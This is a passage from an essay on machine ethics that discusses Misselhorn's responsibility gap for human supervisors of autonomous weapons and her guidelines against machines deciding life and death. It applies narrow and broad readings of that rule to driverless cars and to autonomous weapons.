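Even an attentive supervisor may have only the information the machine provides. If a screen labels a vehicle as an enemy truck, an officer without a separate camera has no way to check. He may also think it unreasonable to doubt a system that has passed long tests. Misselhorn therefore thinks a responsibility gap can arise even when a person is in the loop.

An army could measure how much its supervisors contribute by planting errors among the machine's recommendations and counting how many the supervisors catch. If they approve nearly all the planted errors, their approval does little to control the weapon, and it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them. They would catch more errors if they had independent information, enough time to use it, and permission to refuse without punishment.

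### Should machines decide who lives and dies?

Misselhorn draws three guidelines from the debate about moral machines:

1. Moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it.
2. Machines should not make decisions about the life and death of humans.
3. Humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

Her own design for a care robot fits these guidelines fairly well because the robot follows the values of a user who can overrule it. She is critical of autonomous weapons and wants people to consider driverless cars carefully because their software might choose the victims in unavoidable crashes.

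The rule about life and death can be read narrowly or broadly when applied to cars. The speed at which a car passes a parked van affects the chance that a child stepping out from behind the van will die. If the rule covered every choice of this kind, it would ban driverless cars. On ordinary streets, human drivers have had more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so a ban would probably lead to many deaths. These safety gains seem to outweigh the rule if it is read this broadly.

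On a narrower reading, a car must not single out a person to hit. Manufacturers can follow this rule and keep nearly all the safety gains, because cars rarely face such a choice and can brake in their lane when they do. Manufacturers would give up only the few lives that choosing a victim might have saved.

The distribution of the safety gains matters as well as the total. A cyclist who never agreed to share the road with driverless cars may still be safer because of them, which would be a good reason for her to accept them. If the cars reduced deaths overall but killed more cyclists, she could fairly object.

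The case for weapons is much weaker. Nobody has published a field comparison showing that autonomous weapons make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do. It is also unclear how good they would have to be. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* requires only that robots perform better than the average human soldier. That standard seems too low for machines designed to kill, since British law sets a higher one even for driverless cars, which it aims to make at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

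A lower error rate might not save lives if armies attacked more often. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 4 out of 100 attacks, and an autonomous weapon does so in 2. If the weapon is so cheap and safe for its users that the army carries out 300 attacks instead of 100, the number of attacks that wrongly kill civilians rises from 4 to 6.

The narrow rule also restricts weapons more than cars, because a car would select a person to hit only in a rare emergency, while an autonomous weapon aimed at people does so as its normal purpose. (The rule still allows a missile defence system that shoots down only uncrewed missiles.) If good trials showed that an autonomous weapon aimed at people halved civilian deaths over a whole campaign, keeping the rule would mean accepting deaths that the army could have prevented. It would be hard to justify the rule to the families of those victims, and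 Purves and his co-authors allow that gains of this kind could outweigh their objection.

If armies let software block attacks but not start them, they might get some of this benefit without breaking the rule. A soldier would choose the target, and the software would block the attack if it detected a child or a surrender that the soldier had missed. The software would sometimes block an attack by mistake, and an enemy who escaped might kill someone later. But a person would have chosen the target of every attack that went ahead.
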